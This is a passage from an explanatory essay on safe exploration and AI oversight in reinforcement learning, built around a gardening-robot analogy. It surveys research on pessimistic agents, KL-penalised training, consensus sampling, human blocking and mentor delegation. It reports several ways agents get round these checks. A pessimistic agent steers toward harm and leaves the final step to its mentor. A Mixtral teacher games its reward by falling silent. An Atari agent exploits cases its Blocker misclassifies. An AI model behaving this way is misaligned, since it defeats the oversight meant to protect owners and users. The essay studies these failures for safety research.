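The exception for the mentor is wider than it looks. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin at every step. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. However high $\beta$ is, the pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer looking for a slight bias will eventually become 99% sure that the coin is not fair, which would probably never have happened if the mentor had made every choice. Together with the precedent theorem, this implies that when $\beta$ is high, the toss that finally convinces the observer is probably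 the mentor's own.

An agent can therefore bring a situation close to harm through steps that all have precedents, then hand control to someone who takes the step that causes the harm. If the gardener tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to feed the roses, the robot might feed them more often than he would, stop one dose short of burning the roots, and leave the next decision to him. If he then feeds them because of the toss, he will burn the roots.

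Emergencies pose the opposite problem. If the shed catches fire, the robot has no precedent for either hosing it down or letting it burn. It may find that every option has a worst case of 0 and call the gardener, but the theorem doesn't cover what happens if the gardener fails to answer.

Cohen and Hutter also assume that the agent's models include the true world. They can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every world that a program could simulate, but no computer can run the resulting agent. Even with a manageable collection of models, their algorithm plans by going through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, it must look 44 steps ahead to get within 1% of the right value. If each step has 1,000 possible combinations of action, observation and reward, there are $10^{132}$ sequences to go through.

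A smaller collection of models would almost certainly leave out the real world because, as *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) points out, the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it. One remedy is to let the guarantee weaken in proportion to how far the agent's models are from the real world. But this typically requires a model that is about equally accurate everywhere, and realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions, which for a cautious robot are the ones it has already explored.

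### Safe from the start or only in the end

The precedent theorem's lifelong guarantee stops short of certainty, and the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that this limit applies even to an agent that interprets all evidence about human values correctly. Such an agent can learn almost any utility function, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays could flip bits in its memory to produce exactly this sequence. The chance is extremely small but above zero, so the agent's probability of staying safe for its whole life is below 1. It is presumably still safe *asymptotically*, because in the long run the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny value that a competent learner could allow for.

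The post treats cosmic rays as a risk worth taking and asks whether theorists can aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety. One commenter objected to the title, saying the real point was that nobody had yet found stronger proofs. The commenter thought it should be possible to prove that such a well-designed agent will probably be close to optimal by a given date. Another replied that stronger guarantees already existed for agents that delegate to an advisor.

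The objection seems right. The owner does not need probability 1, and 99.99% over the robot's lifetime would satisfy most people. An asymptotic guarantee, on the other hand, is of little use to her by itself, because it allows the robot to fell the hedge on its first morning. The precedent theorem provides the more useful kind, with a probability slightly below 1 that covers every step from the first. (It does not cover cosmic rays either, since it assumes that the agent runs as designed.)

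### Pessimism about what the owner wants

The agent in the precedent theorem observes a reward after every step. But a robot alone with the hedge has only the reward function its designers wrote, and they may not have thought about hedges. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat this function as evidence about what the designers want instead of taking it literally.

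Their main assumption is that a designer tends to write a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. In symbols, if $w^*$ stands for what she really wants, the probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\eta\; \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, and $\xi$ is the path the robot would take through it if it followed $\tilde w$. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that path, such as how much grass it crosses, and $w^*$ gives each feature its true weight. $\eta$ measures how good the designer is at her job. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from $\tilde w$ to the possible values of $w^*$.

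In the paper's example, called Lavaland, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and the target, but lava covers 5% of the squares in the test maps. A robot that takes her reward function literally drives straight through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot infers that her reward function is no evidence of how she values lava, because any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. It then samples several possible weightings from its beliefs, plans for the worst of them, and goes round the lava.

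This usually worked even when the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. It worked less well when the designer had based her reward function on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to find rewards based on the raw measurements that would explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, so it had more trouble working out what it was unsure about.

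Planning for the worst reward function has an odd weakness, which the paper's appendix explains. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which actions it favours, but it can change which action has the best worst case. The original figures for the hedge take the garden with the hedge as their zero point. We can move the zero point to the garden without the hedge by subtracting each owner's score for cutting from both of her scores:

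| Zero point | Action | She wants it cut | She wants to keep it | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge standing | Cut | +10 | −100 | −100 |
| Hedge standing | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge gone | Cut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge gone | Leave | −10 | +100 | −10 |

Neither owner's preferences have changed, but the pessimistic robot leaves the hedge alone with the first zero point and cuts it down with the second.

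Pessimism about rewards therefore needs a reference point that somebody has to choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. One fixes the value of the starting state at 0, which encourages the robot to stay put when it is very unsure. Another compares each plan with typical behaviour in training. This did best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still includes comparison with baseline features among the ways to plan cautiously.

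The robot also needs a prior over what the designer might want. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes nothing about the possible true rewards except that the robot has such a prior and can roughly update it. If none of the possible reward functions can penalize lava, the worst case won't include a penalty for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids everything its designer overlooked will avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. They suggest it go back and ask the designer.

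### Staying close to someone trusted

A designer could also let the robot pursue an imperfect reward but penalise it for behaving differently from a person she trusts. Companies use a version of this to train language models. They first train a *base model* to predict human text, then reward it for good answers while penalising it for drifting away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

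$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ now stands for the base policy. The penalty is large if the new policy often does things that the base policy hardly ever does, and infinite if it does something the base policy never does.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that penalizing a robot for diverging from a base policy can fail when that policy only imitates the trusted person. Suppose the gardener would never use the saw, but the imitation can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A robot that matches the imitation exactly will pick up the saw one time in a thousand and incur no penalty, even though its divergence from the gardener's own behavior is infinite.

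New situations make this much worse. Suppose it snows for the first time since the robot arrived. One hypothesis is that the gardener will carry on sensibly. Another is that he behaves sensibly until it snows, then does whatever earns the most reward. The two have made identical predictions so far, so the imitation must still assign the second some probability, and more if a short program can describe it. The robot can act as the second hypothesis predicts and incur only a limited penalty over its whole life. More records of the gardener in dry weather can help only by making first occurrences that are simple to describe rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

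They tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another learned to play a teacher that earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). Ten nats is enough for the teacher to always do something the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The teacher used much of its budget early and then mostly said nothing. Silence was a safe way to earn reward because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

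The experiment shows that an agent can use a modest budget to settle into simple behaviour that human teachers would very rarely show. The behaviour in this case was silence, which is not catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues say that the models were too weak to test the full theory.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitation of the gardener, which keeps the most credible models of him and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose one model says that in snow he sweeps the path with probability 0.8 and does nothing with probability 0.2. Another gives 0.5 to sweeping, 0.3 to doing nothing and 0.2 to sawing. The lowest values are 0.5 for sweeping, 0.2 for doing nothing and 0 for sawing. These add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks for help with probability 0.3. If the true model of the gardener is among those it keeps, requiring an agent to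 stay close to the imitation is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the gardener himself. As of 2024, however, Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute the imitation.

### Acting only on agreement

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, take a similar approach that works with existing models. Their method combines $k$ models, of which at least $s$ should be safe, though nobody needs to know which. It picks a model at random and draws an output from it, then accepts the output with probability

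$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give it}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

If it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds, it abstains.

Suppose $s = 2$ and three models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The method accepts it with probability 0.125/0.15, or 83%. If one corrupted model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.2 and the other two each give it 0.0001, the method accepts it about 0.15% of the time.

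Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. If those models each produce one harmful answer in a million and $R$ is 10, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000. The bound holds for every definition of "harmful" at once, so nobody has to supply one. It even covers messages hidden in images, which can be provably impossible to detect by looking at the image.

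The method needs safe models that often agree, but even harmless language models can overlap very little. The overlap measure $Z$ averages the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to each output, then sums those averages over all outputs. The method abstains with probability $(1-Z)^{10}$, which is about 0.1% when $Z$ is 0.5 and about 90% when $Z$ is 0.01. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) shows that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method, and proposes using past acceptance rates to identify and exclude those models.

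The guarantee also applies to one answer at a time, so it doesn't cover harms that build up over many interactions, such as slowly overfeeding the roses. When a chatbot abstains, its user goes without an answer, which is usually a small loss. But if a robot abstains when it finds a rotten tree leaning over the nursery, someone else still has to decide what to do about the tree.

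## Can a mentor judge the danger for the agent?

When the robot abstains from dealing with the rotten tree, a person has to decide what to do. A designer can plan for this by giving the agent a mentor who already knows much of what the agent would otherwise have to learn. In the simplest arrangement, the mentor watches everything the agent does and stops it before it does harm.

### Blocking harmful actions by hand

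In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this with agents learning to play three Atari games. They defined one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty each time. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of the training.

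An agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never to zero, because the agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified.

The block mattered more than the penalty. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause one, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the cause was "catastrophic forgetting". As the agent avoided the bottom of the screen, its network gradually lost what it had learned about the penalty, and the agent had to go back there to relearn it. The Blocker had no such lapses, and it stopped even an agent that the researchers had first trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

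However, a person can't watch every frame for long. Saunders and colleagues calculated that other Atari games would need years of human time. They had also chosen catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment without being skilled at the game. An owner could likewise stop a robot whose saw is already touching the hedge. She couldn't save overfed roses this way, because they would wilt only weeks after the robot gave them the wrong dose.

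Robotics researchers have since tried to reduce the human labour involved. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), ThriftyDAgger uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should step in, while RLIF treats each human intervention as a negative reward. Most such systems still need an operator to watch the robot, choose when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives the last two jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a backstop. This saves the operator work, but the second agent now has to learn to recognise when something is going wrong.

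Blocking also requires the mentor to recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on curiosity, point out that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous courses of action only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. Suppose the gardener always scrubs the patio with plain water and doesn't know that mixing bleach with an acidic descaler gives off chlorine gas. If the robot proposed using both, he might let it go ahead. But if the robot asked him to clean the patio himself, he would use a brush and water. He is therefore safer as a demonstrator than as a judge. Three designs ask a mentor to demonstrate, and they do so less and less often.

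### Handing over one action at a time

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent one extra action, delegation. When the agent delegates, the mentor picks an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees which action the mentor picked and what happened next.

The mentor must meet two conditions in every state. He never takes an action that reduces what an agent could still achieve in the long run, so he never enters a trap. His probability of taking an action that is best in the long run is also greater than some fixed $p$. A mentor who meets both conditions can still be quite bad at the job. In a garden where every task is harmless, a gardener who picked at random among ten tasks would meet them for any $p$ below 0.1. An agent that delegated everything to him would do no better than he does, so the agent has to learn to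 act for itself.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor would behave in it. Like the Thompson sampling agent, it draws one at random and acts on it for a while. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If the mentor would never take that action under even one of them, the agent delegates to the mentor.

Suppose the robot thinks the hedge is equally likely to be yew or cypress. Yew recovers from hard pruning and looks better afterward, but this kind of cypress never regrows from old wood. If the hedge is yew, the gardener prunes it hard one time in ten and otherwise trims it lightly. If it is cypress, he always trims it lightly. When the robot draws the yew hypothesis, the best action is to prune hard. But the gardener would never do that to a cypress, so the robot delegates.

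If he prunes hard, the robot can rule out cypress and prune hard itself from then on. If he trims lightly, the robot gets slight evidence for cypress, because he trims a yew lightly only 90% of the time. After 28 light trims in a row, the probability of yew is just below 5%. Kosoy's agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so with a threshold of 5% the robot would now treat the hedge as cypress and stop asking. It might be wrong, since a yew would get 28 light trims about 5% of the time. That mistake would leave the owner with a slightly shaggy yew, which is much less harmful than killing a cypress.

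Kosoy proves that this agent's regret is a small share of the best achievable reward if the agent looks far enough ahead. An agent with a discount factor of $\gamma$ has a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. As the horizon grows, the regret, as a share of the total, shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of 100 million steps, these two factors are 0.01 and 100.

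Both also have large multipliers. For regret, the multiplier is a constant times

$$\left(N^6 \,\ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{p} + A\right)(\tau + 1)\right)^{1/4},$$

where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, $A$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ reflects how costly a mistake can be when it isn't fatal. With only 10 hypotheses, 5 actions and $p = 0.01$, this is at least 125. If the constant is 1, the theorem promises nothing at all until the horizon passes about 240 million steps. So the proof shows that an agent can learn in a world with traps, but it doesn't show that a gardening robot would learn before the garden's owner had moved house.

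Kosoy's agent also learns facts about its environment and mentor, rather than values. Its hypotheses differ on how the world works and how the mentor behaves, but they all assign the same reward to each state. The robot can learn from the gardener that a hedge is cypress and that hard pruning would kill it, but its reward function already specifies how much a living hedge is worth.

### Disasters the mentor cannot stop alone

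The condition that the mentor never loses any long-run value is so strict that a gardener who met it would hardly need the robot. Suppose gas is leaking in the shed and could catch fire at any moment. Every second of delay loses some expected value, so to meet the condition the gardener must immediately respond to the leak in the best possible way.

An extension of delegative reinforcement learning relaxes the condition by dividing ordinary states into safe ones, where someone has dealt with the threat, and dangerous ones. The mentor has to meet the original condition only in safe states. In dangerous ones he may waste time and occasionally blunder, as long as he has some chance of taking the right step. The regret then grows at most in proportion to

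$$\delta\, \tau^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{-3/4},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of disaster at each step and $\tau$ now stands for the time the best policy needs to end the danger.

Suppose the gas valve has a lock with 30 two-way switches, and turning the valve with the switches in the wrong position ignites the gas. The gardener can recognize the right position when he sees it, but he can only search for it by flicking switches at random, which takes around a billion steps. If the chance of fire is 1 in 24 million per step, the shed will almost certainly burn down first. The robot has a short list of candidate positions. It sets the switches to one of them and delegates the last step to the gardener, who is very unlikely to turn the valve unless the position is right.

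As the locks get longer and the leaks slower, the gardener's chance of failure goes to 1 while the robot's goes to 0. But the bound on the robot's chance falls only with the fourth root of the number of switches, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many switches. The method also again requires the mentor to judge the danger well, so it works for a lock he understands but would not have worked for the bleach and the descaler.

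### Asking where there is most to learn

Kosoy's agent relies on a finite list of states, so it can return to a state and reuse what it saw there. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee for any computable environment, including ones where nothing repeats exactly. Mentee decides whether to defer to the mentor by estimating how much it would learn.

Mentee assigns probabilities to world-models and to policies that the mentor might be following. If the mentor took over for the next $m$ steps, Mentee would update both. The *information gain* is the KL divergence between its new beliefs and its old ones, and Mentee calculates the average it expects. It then defers with probability

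$$\sum_{m \geq 1} \frac{d_{m,0} + d_{m,1} + \dots + d_{m,m-1}}{m^2(m+1)},$$

where $d_{m,k}$ is the smaller of 1 and $\eta V_{m,k}/m$. Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps with the mentor in charge. (Early in its life, Mentee leaves out values of $k$ that reach back before its first step.) The designer chooses $\eta$, and a larger value makes Mentee defer more. The sum covers every length $m$ because some facts come to light only after a long course of action. It looks back over the last $m-1$ steps so that Mentee is likely to let the mentor finish what he has started.

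The expected gain from watching the gardener falls as Mentee learns. Suppose the gardener is sowing a kind of seed whose chance of germinating could be anything from 0 to 1. Watching the first seed gives about 0.28 bits of information on average. After 100 seeds, half of which came up, watching another gives about 0.007 bits. Mentee's prior contains finite uncertainty, so the total it can learn is finite. If it kept deferring with some fixed probability, it would expect to learn an infinite amount, which is impossible. Cohen and colleagues use this argument to prove that the probability of deferring goes to 0. They also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, using the same lenient comparison as before, which allows for a garden the robot has already wrecked.

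In the grid with traps, where Mentee beat the asymptotically optimal agents, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee also earned more than this mentor, while deferring to him on only 6.7% of steps. A mentor can therefore be useful even if he knows nothing about how to do the job well. But Mentee could beat this mentor only because it saw the rewards. He wandered past places that gave rewards, and Mentee learned to go back to them. A robot that could not tell whether the owner was pleased would have learned only to wander as the mentor did.

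Mentee is also safe only while it is deferring, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The rest of the time, it does whatever has the highest expected reward. In the earlier weedkiller example, Mentee would spray whenever it wasn't deferring, despite a 7% chance of poisoning the pond. The pessimistic agent would not spray if its threshold were high enough. Deferring more when there is more to learn doesn't fix this, because how much Mentee could learn about the pond has little to do with how much the owner would mind losing it.

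### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues have the agent decide whether to ask for help based on how familiar its current state is. They treat each state as a point in $n$-dimensional space, where similar states lie close together. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then considers the earlier states where unfamiliarity led it to ask for help and the mentor chose the same action. If the nearest of these is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current state, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action.

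Suppose only the hedge's height varies, and $\varepsilon$ is 5 cm. The algorithm proposes shears for a 1.80 m hedge. If the gardener once chose shears for a 1.82 m hedge, the robot uses them. If he has only chosen them for a 1.20 m hedge, the robot asks him. If the only nearby case is a 1.81 m hedge that he chose to leave alone, the robot also asks, because that choice doesn't support using shears.

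This works only if what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's choice in $s$. *Local generalization* means that there is some constant $c$ such that, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \;\leq\; c\,\|s - s'\|.$$

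The left side is the difference it makes in $s$ if the agent uses what it learned in $s'$ instead of asking again. For situations within $\varepsilon$ of each other, this difference is at most $c\varepsilon$. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two otherwise similar spots on an X-ray, one of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. The agent doesn't need to know $c$, but it needs to measure distances correctly.

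### From copying a mentor to avoiding traps

Plaut and colleagues prove their result with three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

The analysis begins with a learner that finds out after every step what the mentor would have done. If the mentor follows a policy from a known and fairly simple class, existing algorithms can predict his actions with few mistakes. The first reduction makes the learner ask the mentor on about $k$ out of $T$ steps, chosen at random, and learn only from those answers. The modified learner makes at most $T/k$ times as many mistakes as the original would have made in $k$ steps.

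The second reduction adds the familiarity check. The learner may still choose differently from the mentor, but only if the mentor once made the learner's choice in a nearby situation, so each mistake adds at most $c\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. The third reduction proves that an algorithm that keeps this total risk low also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so even if the agent ends up somewhere the mentor would never have gone, it loses at most 1 on each remaining step.

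If we ignore logarithms and constants, an agent with one dimension and a million steps makes about 32,000 random checks and 32 mistakes. The threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so the total extra risk is about 0.032. Multiplying this risk by a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000, or 3% of the maximum possible reward.

The third reduction depends on splitting regret into two parts. Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the agent's states and actions, and let $s^m_t$ be the states that the mentor would have reached from the same start. Then the regret is the expected value of

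$$\underbrace{\sum_t \big[r(s^m_t, \pi^m(s^m_t)) - r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{from worse states}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t \big[r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t, a_t)\big]}_{\text{from worse actions}}.$$

Suppose a garden is worth 1 per day with its hedge and 0.2 without it. The robot cuts down the hedge on the first of 1,000 days, earns 0 that day, and then works exactly as the gardener would. Its regret from worse actions is 1, all from the first day, because on later days the gardener could do no better in the same garden. But its regret from worse states is 0.8 for each of the other 999 days, or 799.2. The forgiving comparison used for Mentee leaves out the regret from worse states.

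Plaut and colleagues limit the regret from worse states by assuming that local generalization also applies to where actions lead. Then, when the robot reuses an answer from a nearby situation, the chance that it goes somewhere the gardener would not have gone is at most $c\varepsilon$.

### How many questions it takes

Regret and queries both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithms and constants. Both are therefore sublinear, but with many dimensions only barely:

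| Dimensions ($n$) | Threshold $\varepsilon$ at a million steps | Growth factor at a million steps | Steps until the factor is 1% of $T$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |

A robot that takes one step per second would reach $10^8$ steps in about three years and $10^{12}$ in about 32,000. Ten numbers can describe a garden only roughly, and even with ten, the agent would ask for help so often that the gardener might as well do the work himself. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that the agent could start with records of past behaviour, so that it wouldn't have to ask about every part of the space.

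### What this does to the regress

Plaut and colleagues' agent sees only situations and the mentor's choices, never a reward, so it behaves the same way whatever the reward function is. The theorem therefore covers every reward function at once. We could let the robot work in the garden for years and only then ask the owner what she values. As long as her reward depends on things the robot could observe, the robot's expected loss compared with the gardener stays within the bound.

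The regress began because an agent had to weigh how bad a trial could be before it knew what was bad. This robot only has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar, without weighing the danger itself. The gardener deals with the danger by choosing what to do, and he doesn't have to explain or even know why he puts down the saw.

However, the guarantee only measures the robot against the gardener. If he would have cut down the hedge, the robot can do so too with zero regret, however much the owner loved it. Kosoy's agent and Mentee can outperform their mentors, but they use rewards to do so. An agent that doesn't know what the owner wants can't measure whether it is improving on the gardener, so it has to rely on how well he knows her.

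Choosing the measure of distance also requires some of this judgement. Suppose two photographs of hedges are 0.01 apart and differ only in that one shows a nest. The gardener trims the hedge without the nest and leaves the other alone. If trimming the hedge with the nest raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5, then $c$ must be at least 50. With two dimensions and a million steps, the regret bound rises from 100,000 to 5 million. That is more than the robot could lose, so the theorem, though still true, no longer guarantees that the nest is safe.

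A better measure would place the two hedges far apart. To build one, a designer has to know that nests matter or find a way for the robot to learn this. The same problem arose with reversibility, where someone had to decide which differences count. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

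The theorem also leaves open how many queries a reduction in regret is worth. Plaut and colleagues keep the number of queries separate from the regret because they see no clear way to trade one off against the other. In the garden, this would mean weighing the gardener's time against a slightly higher risk to the roses. The designer fixes that trade-off in advance by choosing $\varepsilon$ and $k$, so the robot doesn't learn it either.

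### Mentors who make mistakes

Real mentors make mistakes, and the designs handle them differently. In the yew and cypress example, suppose the hedge is cypress and the gardener accidentally prunes part of it hard. In the robot's hypotheses, he never prunes a cypress hard, so it rules out cypress completely. It may then prune the rest of the hedge before anyone notices that the first part isn't growing back. Kosoy's basic theorem assumes that the mentor never makes a fatal mistake, so its guarantee no longer holds after even one.

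Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who is far from optimal, but they assume that he always makes the same choice in the same state. If he habitually overfeeds the roses, the robot will learn to overfeed them too, and this counts as success under the theorem. Mentee can correct this mistake because it sees the rewards and can work out that the roses did better with less food. But that helps only if the rewards reflect what the owner wants and the mistake leaves some roses alive.

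A designer could use a panel of mentors or a single better one, but this makes the shortage of mentors' attention worse. A gardener who gets fifty calls a day may stop thinking carefully about the answers. None of the three theorems covers a mentor who becomes less reliable the more often the agent asks.

### Caution when nobody answers

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue that it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. Even when help is coming, an agent may have to stay safe until it arrives. They therefore replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing.

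Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each situation, it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent measures how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a central situation in which the policy earns a positive reward. The reward changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance, so at a distance of 3 the policy can't lose more than $3c$.

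Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary but can't always succeed. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough for the average distance from the centre to be infinite, an agent that always begins by trying its policy can have infinite expected regret. If all situations are very far from the centre, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret. The policy might earn 1 every time or cause a disaster, and the agent can find out only by trying it, as in Heaven or Hell.

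Between these extremes, the algorithm works within a trusted region whose radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps $T$, or about 14 for a million steps. It divides the region into small cubes and tries the policy in each. If the rewards in a cube are clearly bad, it abstains there from then on. It always abstains outside the region. The regret is sublinear in $T$ if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

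As with the mentor, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. In one dimension, the main part of the bound is $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$. If the hidden constant is 1, this is about 1.9 million after a million steps, while an agent that did nothing would lose at most 1 million. The bound falls below the idle agent's maximum loss only after more than 20 million steps.

This agent does explore, and it learns from results that are bad but not disastrous. To avoid disasters, it has to know $c$, which limits how quickly harm can grow as situations become less familiar. The designer has to supply this limit, just as the designer had to supply a similar rough limit before a robot could safely make its first phone call. The agent also has to observe the reward each time it follows its policy, which a robot alone with the hedge can't do.

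Doing nothing must also be safe. Leaving the hedge alone is safe, at least until the owner comes home, but leaving saplings unwatered in a heatwave or a rotten tree standing over a nursery is not. Liaw and Plaut note that no error in their model is irreparable in every case, because a long enough run can make any single loss small by comparison. A felled hedge is a different kind of loss because the owner misses it every day.

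## Can values be learned without trying anything in the world?

The robot could simulate cutting down the hedge, show the owner a short film of the hedge coming down and the light reaching the kitchen, and ask what she thought. Her answer would be evidence about her values, obtained without cutting down the real hedge.

### Films of things that never happened

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues turned this idea into a method called ReQueST. They assume a user knows what is good and what is unsafe, but can answer only a limited number of questions.

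A program first learns a model of the environment from recordings of earlier behaviour. It can then generate a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, that nobody has carried out. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict her labels. The program generates new trajectories for her to label until she is satisfied with the predictions. An agent starts to act only after this, planning with the environment model and the predicted rewards.

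Random films would waste most of the user's time, so ReQueST searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the environment model, and $J(\tau)$ estimates how useful a label would be. A high $\lambda$ keeps the trajectories realistic, while a low one allows strange trajectories that the networks may learn more from.

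ReQueST uses four versions of $J$ and makes a separate film for each. The first selects behaviour on which the networks' predictions differ, such as hard pruning that some rate as good and others as unsafe. The second selects behaviour with the highest predicted reward. If the networks have learned that shorter grass is always better, this produces a film of a lawn shaved down to the soil, and the owner can object before any robot does it. The third selects behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which produces films of disasters that are rare in ordinary recordings. The fourth selects behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

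Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained in a corner far from the trap, but its test began in the opposite corner, with the trap in the way. Agents that received feedback only on places they had visited in training never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The goal lay up and to the right of the training corner, so the networks at first predicted that going further in that direction would be even better. The user saw this mistake in the films with the highest predicted reward.

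When the test on this map began in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods. In a car racing game, it beat them even though the test environment matched the training environment, mostly because the simpler methods' questions were too similar and rarely covered unsafe states such as driving off the road. Imagined cases therefore seem to help mainly when an agent's own experience leaves out important situations, such as a new garden or a rare accident.

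### Who explores on behalf of the model?

To make a film of a garden without its hedge, the robot has to know what cutting down a hedge does, and someone must first have found that out. For the flat map, Reddy and colleagues wrote the laws of motion into the program. For the racing game, they trained the environment model on random driving, which can itself take the car off the road. They acknowledge that collecting such data may involve visiting unsafe states, but argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so the risk need not be taken again for each one. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations by experts instead.

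Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried something close to this with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying not to fall off its edge. These 160 hours produced about 15,000 trajectories, from which a neural network learned to predict what the agent would see next. Contractors then spent only 10 more hours judging 700 short clips of predicted video, drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good or bad each moment was.

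The agent's task was to eat three apples. A standard learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge over 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two on average, and training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them due to contractors' mistakes.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the environment model and collected new curves for the model's films. The agent was about as safe as before. So at least in this arena, an agent can learn to avoid a cliff without recordings of anyone falling off it.

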